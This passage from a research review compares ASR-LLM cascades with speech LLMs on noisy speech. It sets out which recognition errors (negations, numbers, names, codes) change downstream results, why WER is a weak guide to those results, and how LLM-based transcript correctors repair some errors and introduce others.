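*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* used 1,500 questions from KorQuAD, a Korean reading-comprehension collection. A speech synthesiser read them in a single voice, and the researchers mixed in noise at seven levels. At 0 decibels (dB) the noise is as loud as the speech, and at −10 dB it is louder. Only the question was spoken, and each system also received the passage containing the answer as clean text.

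The cascade consisted of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The speech LLM was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which contains approximately the same language model. The table gives F1 for the answers and Whisper's character error rate.

| Question given as | Character error rate | Cascade | Speech LLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True text | none | 0.819 | not reported | |
| Clean speech | 3.2% | 0.813 | 0.850 | 0.037 |
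| Speech at +5 dB | 6.9% | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.045 |
| Speech at 0 dB | 11.4% | 0.761 | 0.814 | 0.053 |
| Speech at −5 dB | 25.8% | 0.666 | 0.735 | 0.069 |
| Speech at −10 dB | 49.8% | 0.518 | 0.630 | 0.112 |

The cascade kept 97% of its true-text score at a character error rate of 7%, but its score fell quickly as the error rate rose further. Scores fell in much the same way for three other language models given the same transcripts. At −10 dB, the four models kept between 63% and 71% of their true-text scores, and the two with 32 billion parameters did not keep a larger share than the smaller SOLAR-10.7B.

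On clean speech, recognition errors lowered the cascade's score by only 0.006, and the speech LLM still led by 0.031 when the cascade's language model read the true question. Most of the clean-speech lead must therefore come from something other than recognition errors, such as differences in how the two language models were trained. The lead grows by a further 0.075 between clean speech and −10 dB, and this increase is the part of the lead that direct access to the audio best explains.

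In the clean condition, there is almost no loss for transcript repair to recover. At −10 dB the loss is 0.301, but half the characters are wrong, so a corrector working from the text alone would have little information to use.

Even when the average error rate is low, individual transcripts can cause wrong answers. Many Korean words of Chinese origin are built from single syllables, each written as one character, so one wrong character can change the meaning. In one example, a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar became one about "the first dynasty". Qwen2.5-7B's F1 was 0.647 on 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, but the study doesn't report a score for the same questions with correct transcripts, and those questions may have been harder than average.

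In the study, warning the models in the prompt about possible recognition errors did not reliably help. Averaged over the seven noise levels, the warning raised F1 by 0.006 for Qwen2.5-32B and lowered it by 0.002 for EXAONE-3.5-32B, 0.008 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.037 for SOLAR.

### Speech LLMs that behave like cascades

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, argues that many speech LLMs rebuild a transcript internally and then work from it. The hypothesis applies to "text-sufficient" tasks, for which

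I(A; Y) − I(T; Y) ≈ 0,

meaning that the audio adds almost nothing to what the transcript already reveals about the answer. Billa classes trivia questions, news topics, sentiment and commonsense questions as text-sufficient, and emotion and sarcasm as text-insufficient. Because T is the recogniser's output and not the true wording, a task can stop being text-sufficient when noise ruins the transcript.

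Billa compared four speech LLMs with cascades built on Whisper. The table gives accuracy on clean audio, in percent.

| | Trivia | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 + Qwen2.5-7B | 38.8 | 85.0 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 37.5 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 70.5 | 39.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 8.2 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 62.8 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
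| Phi-4-Multimodal | 14.9 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 61.1 | 30.2 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 80.2 | 51.9 | 68.1 |

The cascade beat the three open models on every text-sufficient task, while Gemini beat the cascade on three of the four. These scores reflect differences in both architecture and language model, since the cascade's language model differs from those inside the speech LLMs. Billa therefore built another cascade for each open model, pairing Whisper with that model's own language model, and checked whether the open model and its matching cascade gave the same answer to each item.

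The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two classifiers that agree on 90% of items, and would agree on 50% by chance, have a κ of 0.8. Ultravox and its matched cascade had a κ of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. The matched language model accounts for much of the agreement on commonsense questions, since κ was only 0.65 when the cascade used Qwen2.5-7B instead. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own matched cascade, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85, so the hypothesis fits some speech LLMs much better than others.

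When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of these shared errors the words had been transcribed correctly. Neither a corrector nor direct audio would fix those, because the language model misclassified a story it had received accurately. Other shared errors came from misrecognized speech. In a question about a "mountie" in a subway, both systems misrecognized the word as "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto.

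Billa looked for the hidden transcript with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to its intermediate states to see which words they resemble. In Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the tokens decoded this way appeared in the true transcript. One passage read "the House of Commons in July" where the speaker had said "House of Commons on April 27th 1992". Billa gave the decoded text to a separate copy of Ultravox's language model. The copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (κ = 0.94) but hardly at all on sentiment (κ = 0.14), where its accuracy was 51.3%, close to guessing. The decoded text contains enough keywords to identify a topic, but Ultravox must use more than that to make finer distinctions.

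A second experiment used LEACE, a method that finds the directions in a model's internal states that let a linear predictor recover some property, then erases them. Erasing the directions that predicted an utterance's first word cut accuracy to almost zero on every task, in both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%. Billa concludes that the models need their internal text. However, guessing would score about 50% on a two-way sentiment task, so a score near zero suggests that the models had stopped producing valid answers. The erasure also ran while the models were writing their answers and may have damaged their use of language in general.

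Noise widened the cascade's lead. Billa mixed in babble, or several people talking at once. At 0 dB, the cascade with Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the text-sufficient tasks, while the speech LLMs lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and commonsense questions. On sentiment, Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 behind. On this evidence, replacing a cascade with a speech LLM would move recognition errors inside the model, where engineers have no transcript to correct.

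### What could explain the conflict

The two studies have no speech LLM in common. The Korean study used general noise at signal-to-noise ratios down to −10 dB, while Billa used English speech with babble noise at ratios no lower than 0 dB. The clean text passage in the Korean study may also have helped the speech LLM, which could match unclear words to names in the passage. In Billa's news and sentiment tasks, the model had to classify the spoken words themselves.

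A third study helps separate these explanations. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested systems on turning English commands into structured instructions with fields such as action, object and location. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Whisper large-v3 plus a Qwen2.5 text model of the same size, and fine-tuned both on the same written commands. When given the correct text, the paired systems scored within about a point of each other, so the language models were better matched than in the Korean study. These are the results for the 7B models, in percent.

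| | Cascade, clean | Speech LLM, clean | Cascade, 0 dB babble | Speech LLM, 0 dB babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole command right (Fluent Speech Commands) | 98.3 | 99.3 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
| Intent right (SLURP) | 82.0 | 86.0 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| F1 for details (SLURP) | 59.8 | 65.1 | 20.7 | 22.4 |
| Function call right (in-house commands) | 89.7 | 90.2 | 44.8 | 55.3 |

The speech LLM led in English, under babble and without a passage to consult, so none of those three differences alone can explain the conflict. The most likely remaining cause is the choice of model. Both studies that favour direct audio used Qwen2.5-Omni, which is newer than Qwen2-Audio. The two studies are not independent, however, because the two researchers behind the Korean study also led this one.

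Even Qwen2.5-Omni does not always benefit from the audio. In *Spoken Function Calling*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave it the same synthesised requests as audio and as transcripts, so the language model was the same in both conditions. It produced the right function calls for 49.0% of requests from audio and 48.8% from transcripts by Whisper large-v3-turbo, which had a WER of 13.7%. Transcription errors hurt a stronger text model, Qwen3-32B, which fell from 64.0% on true text to 49.0% on the transcripts. Peng, Gao and colleagues name proper nouns and numbers as the main bottleneck, so a repair that restored those words could help a great deal here.

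Tests on synthesised speech also call for caution because they can favour cascades. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) found that a cascade's lead over a speech LLM on synthetic voices disappeared on natural recordings, and attributed the lead to how easily recognisers transcribe synthetic voices. The Korean study and Billa's text-sufficient tasks both used synthetic voices, so this cannot explain why their results disagree, but both may make cascades look better than they would with real callers.

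### Exact values and speed

For a payment or a prescription, the system needs the exact amount or name as well as the right type of request. Choi and colleagues found the speech LLM's advantage over the cascade less reliable for these details. With the 3B models at 5 dB on SLURP, a collection of requests to a home assistant, the speech LLM identified the intent more often (57.4% compared with 49.9%), but F1 for details was nearly the same, at 38.8 for the speech LLM and 39.0 for the cascade.

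In individual cases, each system made errors that the other avoided. Whisper transcribed "heat down" as "feet down", so the cascade tried to deactivate "feet", while the speech LLM correctly lowered the heat. But when a speaker asked for "some rap music", Whisper transcribed it correctly and the cascade output rap, while the speech LLM identified the right kind of request but output rock. An explicit transcript gives the downstream model an exact word to copy and engineers something to check.

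Direct audio also fails to recover most of the performance lost to heavy noise. On the in-house function calls at 0 dB, the 7B cascade scored 49 points below its result on true text, and the speech LLM recovered about 21% of that loss. On clean SLURP recordings, it recovered 44% of the cascade's loss in intent accuracy.

The speech LLMs were faster than the cascade. On one A100 graphics processor, the 7B model took 0.88 seconds per request, 20.4% less than the cascade's 1.11 seconds. For the 3B model, the reduction was 17.8%. A faster recogniser than Whisper large-v3 would narrow the difference, while adding a separate correction model to the cascade would widen it.

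### Stronger speech models in late 2026

Results from newer models do not clearly favour audio. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), by researchers at Nankai University and Alibaba, tested six models on 354 conversations in ten languages. The English audio was recorded by people, and the rest was synthesised. Each model answered the last turn three times, once each from the true transcript, the audio, and a transcript it had made itself. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the reply met every criterion.

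| | True transcript | Audio | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4 | 42.4 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 32.4 | 58.6 |

Four of the six models did better when they transcribed the speech first. This closed 74% of the performance gap between audio and true text for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83% for Muse Spark. The inequality still holds, since the transcripts contained nothing that wasn't in the audio. These models were evidently worse at reasoning over speech than at transcribing it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Omni had almost no gap to close.

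Most of Muse Spark's difficulty came from the earlier turns. Replacing only those with text added 20.1 points, while replacing only the latest turn added 6.2, although the first change also replaced more audio. A system could therefore keep the newest request as audio and store older ones as text. The remaining gap to the true transcript, 2.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.4 for Muse Spark, is roughly what better transcripts could still add. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash as a shared recogniser brought Muse Spark to 61.9%.

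*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), the English benchmark that supplied these conversations, reported a different pattern with transcripts from Whisper large-v3. On 385 tasks that did not depend on background sounds, vocal cues or interruptions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded on 55.6% from audio and 49.9% from transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking did better with transcripts, at 45.7% compared with 41.6%. The source of the transcripts may explain why they hurt Gemini 3 Pro Preview but helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used transcripts it had produced itself. However, the two experiments also used different model versions and sets of conversations. On 67 tasks that did depend on cues or interruptions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.3% from audio and 34.3% from transcripts, a gap that correcting the transcribed words would not close.

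In live conversation, a cascade can also fail because of timing. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which tests spoken tool use, GPT-Realtime, which takes audio directly, completed 60% of tasks, while a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o completed 45%. The gap was widest when speakers corrected themselves, at 59% compared with 18%. In one case, a traveller changed the destination from Rome to Milan, but Whisper had finalised the text before the correction arrived. GPT-4o never received the word "Milan", and neither would a corrector placed between the two models. However, two of the five speech models, Grok and Ultravox, completed fewer tasks than the cascade.

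In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen voice agents through simulated calls to an electricity company. Speech-to-speech models took the top four places, and the best, Grok Voice, completed 44.7% of calls. But many of the cascades used the older GPT-4.1 mini, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of relying on transcripts. Background noise affected both designs. Across all fourteen agents, completion fell from 38.7% on clean audio to 8.6% with a television playing, partly because agents mistook the broadcast for the caller and answered it.

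## Which recognition errors change what the downstream model does

Reranking and error correction help the downstream model only if they fix errors that would have changed its output. Researchers usually judge these methods by how much they lower word error rate (WER), which can fall without changing that output.

### One changed word in a tool call

The tool-calling study by Wang and colleagues tests this most directly. Recognition errors lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 7.4 to 10.4 percentage points, depending on the recogniser. Of the 594 requests, 540 required a single call to a software tool and the rest required no call. A call counted as correct only if the tool and all its arguments were right. With transcripts from Whisper large-v3, the model chose the right tool 86.9% of the time instead of 91.3%. When it did choose the right tool, it got the arguments right 85.1% of the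 time instead of 89.5%.

These totals can't show which errors caused the harm, because one transcript may contain several. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a protocol, SpeechEvalX, in which they rewrote 210 of the requests so that each version differed from the true text by one edit. In their example, "Set the temperature to 22", one version changes "the" to "a" and another changes "22" to "32". Both versions have one wrong word in five, a WER of 20%, but only the second sets the wrong temperature.

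The loss for each type of word is the number of correct actions the edits broke, minus the number of wrong actions they happened to fix, divided by 210. Edits to negations broke 58 actions and fixed 4, a loss of 54/210, or 25.7 percentage points. The last column of the table covers real errors by the three recognisers and shows how many of the transcripts with an error in that type of word led to a failed action.

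| Word changed | Loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Loss, Llama-3.1-8B | Real errors followed by failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 | 23.3 | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| Number, date or identifier | 21.9 | 19.0 | 35 of 104 (34%) |
| Name of a person, place or product | 17.1 | 15.7 | 37 of 128 (29%) |
| Word that selects the action | 12.4 | 10.5 | 23 of 87 (26%) |
| Other argument value | 9.5 | 8.6 | 29 of 159 (18%) |
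| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 3.3 | 19 of 201 (9%) |
| Other non-critical word | 1.4 | 1.0 | 17 of 236 (7%) |

Editing a word that the action depended on lowered Qwen's score by 17.3 points on average, compared with 2.1 points for other words. The order of the top two rows, negation and numbers, is less certain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (20.0 to 31.9 and 16.7 to 27.6). Of the 216 broken actions, 103 had a wrong argument value and 42 used the wrong tool.

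Matching the edits matters because number errors may occur more often in requests that are hard for other reasons. When Wang and colleagues dropped the matching, the average loss for the important words rose from 17.3 to 20.6 points, exaggerating the effect.

Matching the edits doesn't make them equally likely in practice, though, and a recogniser may seldom confuse "22" with "32". The real errors give a better idea of how often each type occurs, although a transcript with several errors can appear in several rows. Function words and other non-critical words account for 437 of the 957 entries in the last column (46%), but only 36 of the 180 failures (20%). A corrector that repaired only those words could therefore lower WER a great deal but prevent few failures. Negation errors were the most dangerous but also the rarest, and account for 11% of the failures, compared with 40% for names and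 numbers together.

The loss for numbers is also smaller than expected. Only 51 of the 210 number edits broke a correct action, although a model that copied the wrong number into its call would fail every time. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the others did not. Some requests may have given the same information twice, or the altered text may have been close enough for the model to work out the original.

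The audio was synthetic, the requests were all in English and the two language models were small. A larger model might recover more garbled names and verbs from context, but a misrecognized number, such as 32 in a request for 32 degrees, would be no easier to detect. Real callers also hesitate and restart sentences, which would change the mix of errors.

### Measures that take meaning into account

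Because WER counts an error in "the" the same as an error in "22", a better measure might weight errors by how much they change the meaning. Wang and colleagues compared several such measures by training a simple classifier to predict which edits would break an action. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it gives a harmful edit a higher risk than a harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

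| Information about the edit | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size and type of edit, length of request, benchmark | 0.62 |
| + distance between BERT's representations of the two sentences | 0.68 |
| + Semantic-WER, which gives extra weight to names and sentiment | 0.70 |
| + whether the edit touched an important word | 0.73 |
| + the word's role, such as number or negation | 0.78 |

General measures of meaning help predict which recognition errors change what the downstream model does, and knowing a word's role in the request improves the prediction. A classifier trained on Qwen's failures predicted Llama's with an AUC of 0.74 with the roles and 0.69 without them. Someone choosing between two correctors could use the roles to see which one repairs the errors that matter, but a live system couldn't use them because assigning them requires the true transcript and the correct action.

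### How many errors long conversations tolerate

A tool call depends on one short request, so a single misrecognized word can change it. In a long meeting, people repeat names and decisions, which gives the model more context. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, built the ENDow framework to measure how much transcription error language understanding tasks can tolerate.

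A speech synthesiser read existing transcripts aloud in one voice, echo and office noise were added, and Whisper small.en transcribed the result. This gave seven versions of each transcript: the true text, one from clean speech, and five from speech with noise between 10 and −10 dB. At the noisiest level, the word error rate was about 90%. Four language models then summarised meetings, answered questions about interviews and court hearings, and labelled single utterances by dialogue act (such as making a statement, asking a question or agreeing).

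For each model, Shapira and colleagues report a noise-toleration point, the lowest WER at which its score is significantly worse than on the true text. It is the WER w for which

upper(w) = lower(0),

where upper and lower are the ends of the 95% confidence interval around the score.

| Task and measure | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ranked by a model | 19.5% | 7.0% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
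| Questions, approximate match | 34.1% | 30.2% | 5.1% | 21.4% |
| Questions, F1 | 32.4% | 26.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| Dialogue acts, macro-F1 | 56.0% | 61.5% | 70.9% | 43.9% |

These figures don't mean that a WER below 20% is safe for summaries. A small test set raises the toleration point because its confidence intervals are wide. A model that does the task badly even without recognition errors also raises it, because its score has little room to fall. This probably explains why dialogue-act labelling looks so robust, since all four models were poor at it.

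On question answering, the two best models got worse at a lower WER than the others did. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 was significantly lower at a WER of only 3.7%, and GPT-4o-mini's at 5.0%. The answers were short phrases copied from the transcript, so one wrong word could spoil an answer that the model had correctly located. For this kind of task, recognition errors don't necessarily matter less when the downstream model is stronger.

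### What perfect repair of each type of word would be worth

Shapira and colleagues then repaired one type of word at a time. They aligned each faulty transcript with the true one and corrected only the errors involving that type, such as nouns. In one sentence, Whisper had transcribed "employers" as "lawyers". The noun repair corrected this but left a wrong verb earlier in the sentence. A real corrector can't work this way because it doesn't have the true transcript. The experiment therefore shows how much perfect repair of each type of word would help, but it doesn't measure how much of that improvement a corrector would achieve.

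They score each repair by

effectiveness = relative gain in task score / √(fall in WER),

averaged over the noise levels. A repair that raises the task score by 5% and lowers WER by one point scores 0.05/√0.01, or 0.5. One that raises the task score by 10% but lowers WER by 16 points scores 0.10/√0.16, or 0.25. The measure therefore favours repairs that achieve a lot with few changes, even if their total benefit is smaller. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini.

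| Words repaired | Summaries | Questions | Dialogue acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.499 | 0.311 | 0.735 |
| Nouns | 0.305 | 0.211 | 0.203 |
| All content words | 0.479 | 0.202 | 0.212 |
| All other words | 0.181 | 0.133 | 0.285 |
| Adjectives | 0.135 | 0.120 | 0.290 |
| Verbs | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.158 |
| Adverbs | −0.023 | 0.071 | 0.107 |

Repairing names was the most effective option for questions with all four models and for summaries with three. For dialogue acts, however, one model's high score for repairing names comes mainly from lightly damaged transcripts, where the repair changes so few words that a small gain looks very efficient. Repairing names slightly lowered the score with the other three models. The two Llama models gained most from repairs to non-content words, which include question words such as "what".

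Verbs mattered little in these conversations, but in Wang and colleagues' requests, an error in the word that selects the action lowered performance by 12.4 points. The two results are compatible because the verb in a one-line command may be the only clue to which tool the speaker wants, while a summary of a long meeting rarely depends on any single verb.

The clearest evidence against relying on WER comes from transcripts with the same WER but different errors. Repairing all the content words in the worst transcripts lowered their WER from about 90% to about 40%. GPT-4o-mini summarized both these transcripts and unrepaired ones with a WER of about 40%. Acting as the judge, it much preferred its summaries of the repaired transcripts.

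### Comparing recognisers by WER and by results

A team choosing a recogniser wants to know whether a lower WER also means better downstream results. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* tested this with seven recognisers. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote questions about each true transcript, and GPT-4o-mini answered them once from the true transcript and once from the ASR transcript. The answer error rate is the share of answer pairs that GPT-4o judged to be different.

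On Fleurs, a collection of read sentences, recognisers with a lower WER generally had a lower answer error rate too. Whisper large had a WER of 5.6% and an answer error rate of 14.8%, and Whisper tiny had 14.8% and 24.8%. On European Parliament speeches, WER fell by almost half between Whisper medium and Whisper large, from 36.6% to 19.0%, but the answer error rate fell only from 47.4% to 43.5%. On LibriSpeech, the recogniser with the lowest WER (2.8%) had a slightly higher answer error rate than Whisper large (26.4% compared with 25.4%).

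An answer error rate of 26% is surprisingly high for transcripts with fewer than three wrong words in a hundred. The study doesn't report how often GPT-4o-mini's answers differed when it read the same correct transcript twice, so part of that figure may come from variation in the model's answers rather than from recognition errors. Such variation would also make recognisers look more alike than they are.

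In *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link. They made 300 recordings of 85 people reading workplace messages full of codes, addresses and commands, and ran 19 recognisers on them. A recording counted as a success only if every code, address and command could be recovered from the transcript. The rank correlation between WER and the success rate was −0.22, where −1 would mean that a lower WER always went with more successes.

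Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), a later run of the same benchmark with 17 recognisers, shows how far the two measures can diverge. AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro got 94.5% of words right but succeeded on only 30.3% of recordings, while Cartesia Ink 2 got 90.8% of words right and succeeded on 62.0%. The best recogniser, GPT Live Transcribe, recovered 91.4% of individual values but succeeded on 67.7% of recordings. Each recording contains about five values, and one wrong value is enough to fail it. If errors were independent, a 91.4% chance of recovering each value would give a success rate of about 64%.

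These results seem to conflict with Bao's correlation of 0.88 between WER and downstream loss, and with Wang and colleagues' finding that three recognisers ranked in the same order by WER and by correct actions. Part of the explanation is probably that the recognisers in the Vals AI run were all similarly accurate, getting between 89.6% and 96.0% of words right, so small differences in how they handle codes can easily outweigh differences in WER. The benchmark also contains many more codes than most speech does, and it scores transcripts without running a downstream model on them. WER can still distinguish good recognisers from bad ones, but it is a poor way to choose between good ones.

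### Names, codes and addresses

Voice agents often need a name or code before they can do anything else. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a caller who fails the identity check because the agent mishears their name. The rest of the call then depends on whether spelling it out works. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, reviewed 242 test conversations with retail and telecom agents and found recognition errors in names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. Spelling out a name didn't always help, and even when some callers gave a phone number in exactly the format requested, the system got it wrong, asked again and often handed the call to a person.

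*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) compared seven cascades on 213 simulated service calls. The share of names, codes and dates that a cascade's recogniser got right had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks the cascade completed. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. However, the cascades also used different language models. Two cascades used the same recogniser, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 60.9% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 46.5%. Some of the correlation may therefore come from better recognisers being paired with stronger language models.

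Errors in names barely affect WER because names are rare. In the English dictation used in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, names made up 183 of 10,776 words. Deepgram's recogniser was 9.7 percentage points less accurate on names than on other words, which added only about 0.2 points to its WER. Much of the gap came from whispered messages and recordings with a fan running. In quiet recordings, no recogniser was clearly worse on names than on other words.

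With accented speech the problem can be much larger. *Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) studied English learners in India, Indonesia and Latin America. Their service had been using a small version of Parakeet, which had a WER of 13% to 21% and got only about 54% of names right. Whisper got 77% to 79% right. The test required exact spelling, so "agatha cristee" counted as an error, though a downstream model would probably recognise the novelist.

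For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (2026), Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by the name of a San Francisco street. On average, 15 recognisers got 44% of the names wrong (Together AI's *how speech models fail*, a post about the same study, gives 39%). The average includes some very small models, but even the largest Whisper model got 27% wrong, with a WER of 14%. When the researchers looked up transcripts from Whisper base on Google Maps, the results were on average 1.26 miles from the intended street for people whose only primary language was English, and 2.4 miles for people with a different primary language. Those distances remained even though Google Maps corrected some misspellings, such as "Alemony" for "Alemany".

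The damage from errors in each kind of value depends on how often recognisers make them and what happens when they do. Errors in numbers were among the most harmful in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but in the Vals AI results recognisers recovered 98% to 99% of plain numbers and dates. They recovered only 62% of email addresses, 57% of postal addresses and 46% of web addresses. For clear recordings like these, a repair method would help more with addresses than with ordinary amounts, though noise could change that.

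### Whether the harmful errors leave a fluent sentence

If most harmful errors leave a fluent sentence, as mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" does, rerankers and text-only correctors are weakest where a correction would help most. This is still an inference because neither Wang and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues measured how fluent their faulty sentences were, but other results are relevant to it.

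In the French experiment by Bañeras-Roux and colleagues, rescoring helped numbers and proper names least, which fits the inference, but the experiment used older language models. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* tested newer ones and found that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash could correct many errors but often failed on uncommon words.

Pronouns are another example. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, the recogniser replaced pronouns more often than any other kind of word, and almost every swap of one pronoun for another changed the meaning. "He" and "she" fit the same sentences equally well. Such an error may not affect a tool call, but in a police interview it could change who is recorded as doing what. However, many of these swaps occurred in runs of consecutive errors, so the surrounding text may have looked wrong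 even when the pronoun seemed plausible.

The street names show how little context can help. Some of the recognisers accept a prompt. When Zhou and colleagues used it to say that the speaker was about to give an address, accuracy hardly changed. When they listed all 29 possible streets in the prompt, average accuracy was still only 76%, even though these recognisers also had the audio. A text-only corrector that receives "I'm on Bont" could detect an error, but without a list of streets it would have little reason to choose "Font".

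Spotting an error and knowing the right word are separate problems, as one of Vals AI's examples shows. In a message about a returned parcel, GPT-4o's transcription changed "RMA-WRONG" to "RMA-WROMG", which a language model could easily repair. It also changed the serial number "SN-K8R-2001" to "SN-KHR-2001", and "lakeroute" in a web address to "lakeroot". Nothing in the text favors the correct version of either. The oddest-looking error, "DEP tag" for "taped tag", was harmless.

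A corrector can detect and repair some harmful errors. In the study by Choi and colleagues, Whisper transcribed "heat down" as "feet down", which makes no sense as a command to a home assistant, so a corrector with information about what the device can do might well restore "heat". By contrast, *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* found that one wrong character in Korean could turn a question into a different, equally sensible one.

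The inference therefore holds best for numbers, codes and pronouns, and less well for famous names and command words. It probably also holds well for negation, since "do cancel it" reads about as well as "don't cancel it", but none of these studies tested whether a reranker or corrector can repair negation errors. Wang and colleagues' matched sentences could be used to test the inference directly. Scoring each edited sentence against the original with a language model would show whether the edits that break the most actions also lower the score least.

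## Whether correction repairs more than it breaks

A corrector can also introduce harmful errors by changing words that the recogniser got right. In one medical dictation, the speaker said "loss of hair", and Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed it correctly. When the same model was then asked to correct its transcript without the audio, it wrote "loss of hearing". Both are common complaints and read well, so the new wording would give a downstream model no sign of the error.

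Correctors sometimes change words that the recogniser got right, which researchers call over-correction. How often this happens depends on the kind of corrector. The worst published results come from zero-shot correction of a single hypothesis, in which a general-purpose language model that hasn't been trained for the task is given one transcript and an instruction. Correctors trained on a recogniser's N-best lists do little damage to transcripts of speech similar to their training data, but they can do a lot on other data.

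### Repairs and damage as separate counts

The "loss of hair" example comes from Kudryavtsev and colleagues, who measured what changes when a corrector receives the recording as well as the text. In their exact breakdown of WER, the reduction equals the repaired words minus the damaged words plus the insertions removed, divided by the reference length. If a corrector repairs 30 words in a 1,000-word test, damages 18 and adds 5 that nobody spoke, WER falls by (30 − 18 − 5)/1,000, or 0.7 points, even though the corrector introduced 23 new errors.

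The study used 3,000 Russian sentences on scientific subjects read by a speech synthesiser, 300 clips from Russian audiobooks and 300 English medical dictations. After removing clips with missing outputs, the researchers analysed 2,260, 270 and 284 of them respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected both its own earlier transcript of the audio and one from an independent recogniser, GigaAM for Russian and Whisper large-v3-turbo for English. It corrected each transcript once from the text alone and once with the recording, always zero-shot and from one hypothesis. The table gives the break-rate, the share of error-free transcripts in which correction introduced an error.

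| | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's text, text only | Recogniser's text, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

The break rates for the audiobooks and dictations are based on few error-free transcripts, and they count spelling changes as errors. Even so, the rates are much lower with audio in most rows.

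Repairs followed a different pattern. When Gemini corrected the recogniser's text, having the audio increased repairs on all three corpora. On medical dictation, the share of reference words repaired rose from 2.06% to 3.31%. For example, Whisper had written "see you soon" for "seizure", and Gemini restored the word only when it had the recording. When Gemini corrected its own draft, it made fewer repairs with the audio than without it. From the text alone it changed "forxa" to the diabetes drug "forxiga", but with the recording it left the error in place. The audio may have added nothing new because Gemini had already used it to produce the draft.

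WER can hide changes in repairs, damage and insertions. When Gemini corrected its own medical drafts, adding the audio reduced damage by 1.72 points, but it also reduced repairs by 0.74 points and left 1.08 points more insertions. The net difference in WER was −0.09 points, which on its own would suggest that the audio made no difference. Much of the increase in insertions came from the spelling of compounds such as "post operative".

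The split also doesn't show when correction replaces a wrong word with a more misleading one. Whisper transcribed the antifungal drug oxiconazole as "oxyconosol", and text-only correction changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. Because one wrong word replaced another, WER and the three components stayed the same. The second error is probably worse for a downstream model, because "oxyconosol" looks like a mistake and "oxycontin" doesn't.

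The instructions differed between the two versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the audio. The text-only prompts asked for edits under strict rules, such as leaving a fragment unchanged when unsure. The prompts with audio asked for a careful transcription and told the model to trust the recording over the text. The strict rules should have reduced damage, which makes the higher text-only break rates more convincing. But they also forbade some repairs the audio prompts encouraged, so the extra repairs made with audio are an upper limit on what the audio contributed. Wording alone can have a large effect. Transcribing the medical recordings a second time with a different prompt, and without the draft, lowered WER by 2.53 points.

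### The break-even point

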